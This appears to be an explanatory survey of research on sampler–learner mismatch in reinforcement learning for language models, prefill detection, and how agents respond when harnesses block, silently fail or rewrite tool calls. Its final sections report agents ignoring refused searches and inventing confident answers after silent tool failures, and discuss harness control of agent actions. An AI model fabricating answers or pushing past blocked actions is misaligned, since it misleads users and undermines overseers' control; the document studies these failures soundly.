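*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards complete outputs. If outputs that start with A receive lower rewards, training can make A less likely, even though the mask allows it. Even without such training, the benefits of masking can outweigh its distortion. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a constraint that matched the task helped a small model, Gemma-2-2B, more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

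### Training on tokens from a different distribution

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses a fast inference engine, the sampler, to write responses and a separate trainer, the learner, to compute the gradient. The training record contains the tokens the sampler drew, but the learner may compute their scores from different probabilities than the sampler used. This mismatch biases the gradient, much as scoring a clipped action with the density of the unclipped actions does.

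Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split the expected update after a given stretch of text into two parts:

E_q[R · ∇log p] = E_q[R] · E_q[∇log p] + Cov_q(R, ∇log p).

Here q is the sampler's distribution, p is the learner's, and R is the reward, usually minus the average for the same prompt. The covariance contains the information about which tokens did well. The first part, which they call drift, depends only on the average reward. It is zero if q equals p. Otherwise it moves the learner toward the sampler when the average is positive and away from it when the average is negative.

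Many samplers drop the least likely tokens to avoid nonsense. Suppose the learner gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler drops the third and draws the others with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If every token earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, so the average update should be zero. Instead, it changes the three logits, the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities, in proportion to 0.067, 0.033 and −0.1. The third token becomes less likely even though the sampler never draws it. If every token earns a reward of −1, the signs reverse and the third token becomes more likely, although the sampler always blocks it.

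Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) show in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that the drift in the second case can reinforce itself. Long responses fail more often and contain more tokens, so the average token in a batch can have a negative reward even if the average response does not. The push toward blocked tokens then grows as the learner gives them more probability. In a simplified model of this process, the drift speeds up until the blocked tokens hold two thirds of the probability, whereas in the clipping example it slowed with distance past the limit. In experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on unseen mathematics problems fell from 45.8% to zero within 50 training steps.

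### Keeping the sampling mask

The report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a direct remedy. The sampler saves which tokens it allowed at each step, and the trainer applies the same mask before computing probabilities. In the example, the learner then also uses probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the drift disappears. The blocked token gets no learning signal. DeepSeek reports that the mask helped keep responses in a consistent language, but gives no figures for its effect.

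Wang and colleagues measured the effect of an equivalent correction on a 9-billion-parameter model. Ten steps of training changed its accuracy as follows:

| Sampler and learner | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Before these ten steps | 78.7% |
| Truncated sampler, ordinary learner | 75.3% |
| Truncated sampler, learner with the same mask | 84.2% |
| No truncation | 84.0% |

The model had already trained for 20 steps without the correction, so part of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage. Importance sampling, the better-known remedy, hardly helped, and 98% of the effect remained in the 2-billion-parameter experiments. It multiplies each token's contribution by p/q, which is 0.9 for both allowed tokens in the example, so the drift shrinks by only a tenth. Reweighting the sampled tokens cannot make up for tokens the sampler never draws. Switching truncation off during training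 also works, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) uses this simpler option.

### When the same weights give different probabilities

Even without truncation, the sampler and the trainer can compute different probabilities from identical parameters, because they add numbers in different orders and computers round each sum. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2.

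*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by using a sampler whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's. With an ordinary sampler, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280 of training, then fell to a score of 0.067 on competition mathematics. With the matching sampler, it reached 0.534, so small rounding differences alone can ruin a long training run.

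PPO-style algorithms need the probability each token had when the sampler drew it. The same paper also tests whether recording these probabilities accurately is enough to keep training stable. In a smaller model, training reward stayed around 0.93 with the matching sampler. With the ordinary sampler, reward eventually collapsed to nearly zero when the trainer recomputed the probabilities, and dropped to about 0.4 when the sampler passed on the true ones. Reward still fell with the true probabilities because the trainer computed its gradients from a slightly different model than the one that generated the responses.

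Importance sampling can in principle correct a numerical mismatch, since the sampler can still draw every token. But it weights each token by p/q, which can be very large for a rare token. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated that the exact correction raised a bound on the gradient's noise more than twentyfold in one model. Engineers therefore cap the ratio, which brings back some bias. Marek and Ryabinin's alternative, score centering, subtracts the average score under the sampler, E_q[∇log p], from each token's score. This removes the drift without multiplying by a large ratio.

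Which correction works better depends on whether the mismatch grows. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) compared a quantised sampler, which stores its numbers at low precision, with a stale one, which kept its original parameters while the learner's changed. The gap in log-probability stayed near 0.02 per token with the quantised sampler but grew by two orders of magnitude with the stale one. The table gives accuracy on arithmetic puzzles after 40 steps, averaged over three runs of a small model that started at 8.2%.

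| Correction | Quantised sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No mismatch, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |

With a stale sampler, the bias from one update moves the learner further from the sampler, which increases the bias in the next. The gap between their parameters can keep growing until the learner's parameters are copied to the sampler. The effect of rounding on the learner also adds up, even if the rounding gap stays constant. At step 20, the uncorrected quantised run was about 1.6 times as far from mismatch-free training as two mismatch-free runs were from each other. At step 40, it was 13 times as far.

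Another approach is to discard the most mismatched data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops responses on which the sampler and learner differ too much, but only if their reward was below average. *CARM* (2026) tested that restriction with its own measure of mismatch. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 60.3% with the restriction and 75.6% when the same rule applied to all responses, so training on even a correct answer can do harm if the current policy was very unlikely to produce it.

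### Whether models notice words they did not choose

A language model keeps internal results from earlier positions in the text, and these can hold traces of what it was about to write, although it never receives a list of the tokens it would have produced. Researchers test for these traces with prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer themselves.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's answer. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when the researchers also added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal activity before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. This suggests that the model compares the word with its own earlier activity instead of only judging whether it fits the text.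 The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B. The model correctly reported a prefill when its answer began with a topic the user had not requested. The researchers then replaced its stored results for the user's question with those for a question that did request the topic, and the model stopped reporting the prefill. The reverse swap made it report a prefill that had not happened. These interventions are good evidence that the model compares its intention with its output, the same comparison an anti-windup controller uses, but they do not show how reliably models do this in ordinary use.

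Detection rates are hard to interpret because they depend on how the model is questioned. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one test tells the model that someone may have tampered with its answer and makes it choose between "me" and "not me". *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which describes the detection rates in earlier work on altered reasoning as modest, warns that models tend to say yes to such questions. It therefore changes the model's answer and observes whether the model objects without being asked. This result can also be ambiguous, because a model that abandons a harmful prefilled answer may be refusing the content without having noticed the tampering.

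Prefilling usually inserts text that the model would not have written. A decoding mask may only replace one plausible token with another, which should be much harder for the model to detect. There seems to be no direct test of whether models detect masking, or whether detecting it would change what they write next.

### Blocked and rewritten tool calls

Many language models act through tools. The model writes a request, such as a search or a command to delete a file, and a program called the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. A harness could block the request and report an error, block it and return something that looks like success, or carry out a different request. No study seems to have compared these three responses to the same request. The closest evidence comes from studies of tools that fail.

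*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into tools in 1,920 trials with six models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) asked questions that the available documents could not answer and had the search tool either return irrelevant passages or openly refuse.

| Test | Silent failure | Reported failure or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent treats a tool's result as a problem, six models | 58.8% | 91.3% |
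| Agent declines to answer, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 83.7% |
| Agent declines to answer, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 3.2% |

In the first test, agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. An explicit error raised this rate about twice as much as a silent wrong value did. But noticing more failures did not mean recovering from more of them. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the recovery rate.

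The last row shows that some models continue even when a tool openly refuses a request. Search-R1, a search agent, also continued, declining to answer in under 1% of cases, possibly because its training rewarded only exact answers and never "unknown". For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, an instruction in the prompt worked better than the tool's refusal, raising the share of declined questions to 17.3%. A refused search is an imperfect substitute for a blocked action because the agent learns that the answer is missing, not that the request was forbidden.

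A silent failure can mislead an agent immediately, without errors accumulating. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident, invented answer. In these runs, the agent accepted bad data on first contact, before any retries or gradual drift from the task. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports similar rates of 10–25% and attributes them almost entirely to whether the tool's response signalled the failure. A one-sentence addition to the prompt, naming a failure state, cut the rate about tenfold.

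A warning may not be enough if the agent treats an answer as required. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time after being warned that a value was unreliable. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, and having the harness withhold the value and report the block reduced it to 1.7%.

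Rewritten calls could cause a different error, in which the agent is wrong about what its calls did. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, and the harness moves it elsewhere but reports that the deletion succeeded. The agent may later count on disk space that is still in use, and each further rewrite could add another false statement to the text it works from. To test whether these errors accumulate, researchers could rewrite 1, 5 or 20 calls in otherwise identical tasks and tell the agent about the changes in half of the runs. They could then let the agent continue with the harness changing nothing. Training some agents with the changes reported and others without would show whether silent rewriting also teaches agents to repeat or escalate the requests that the harness changes.
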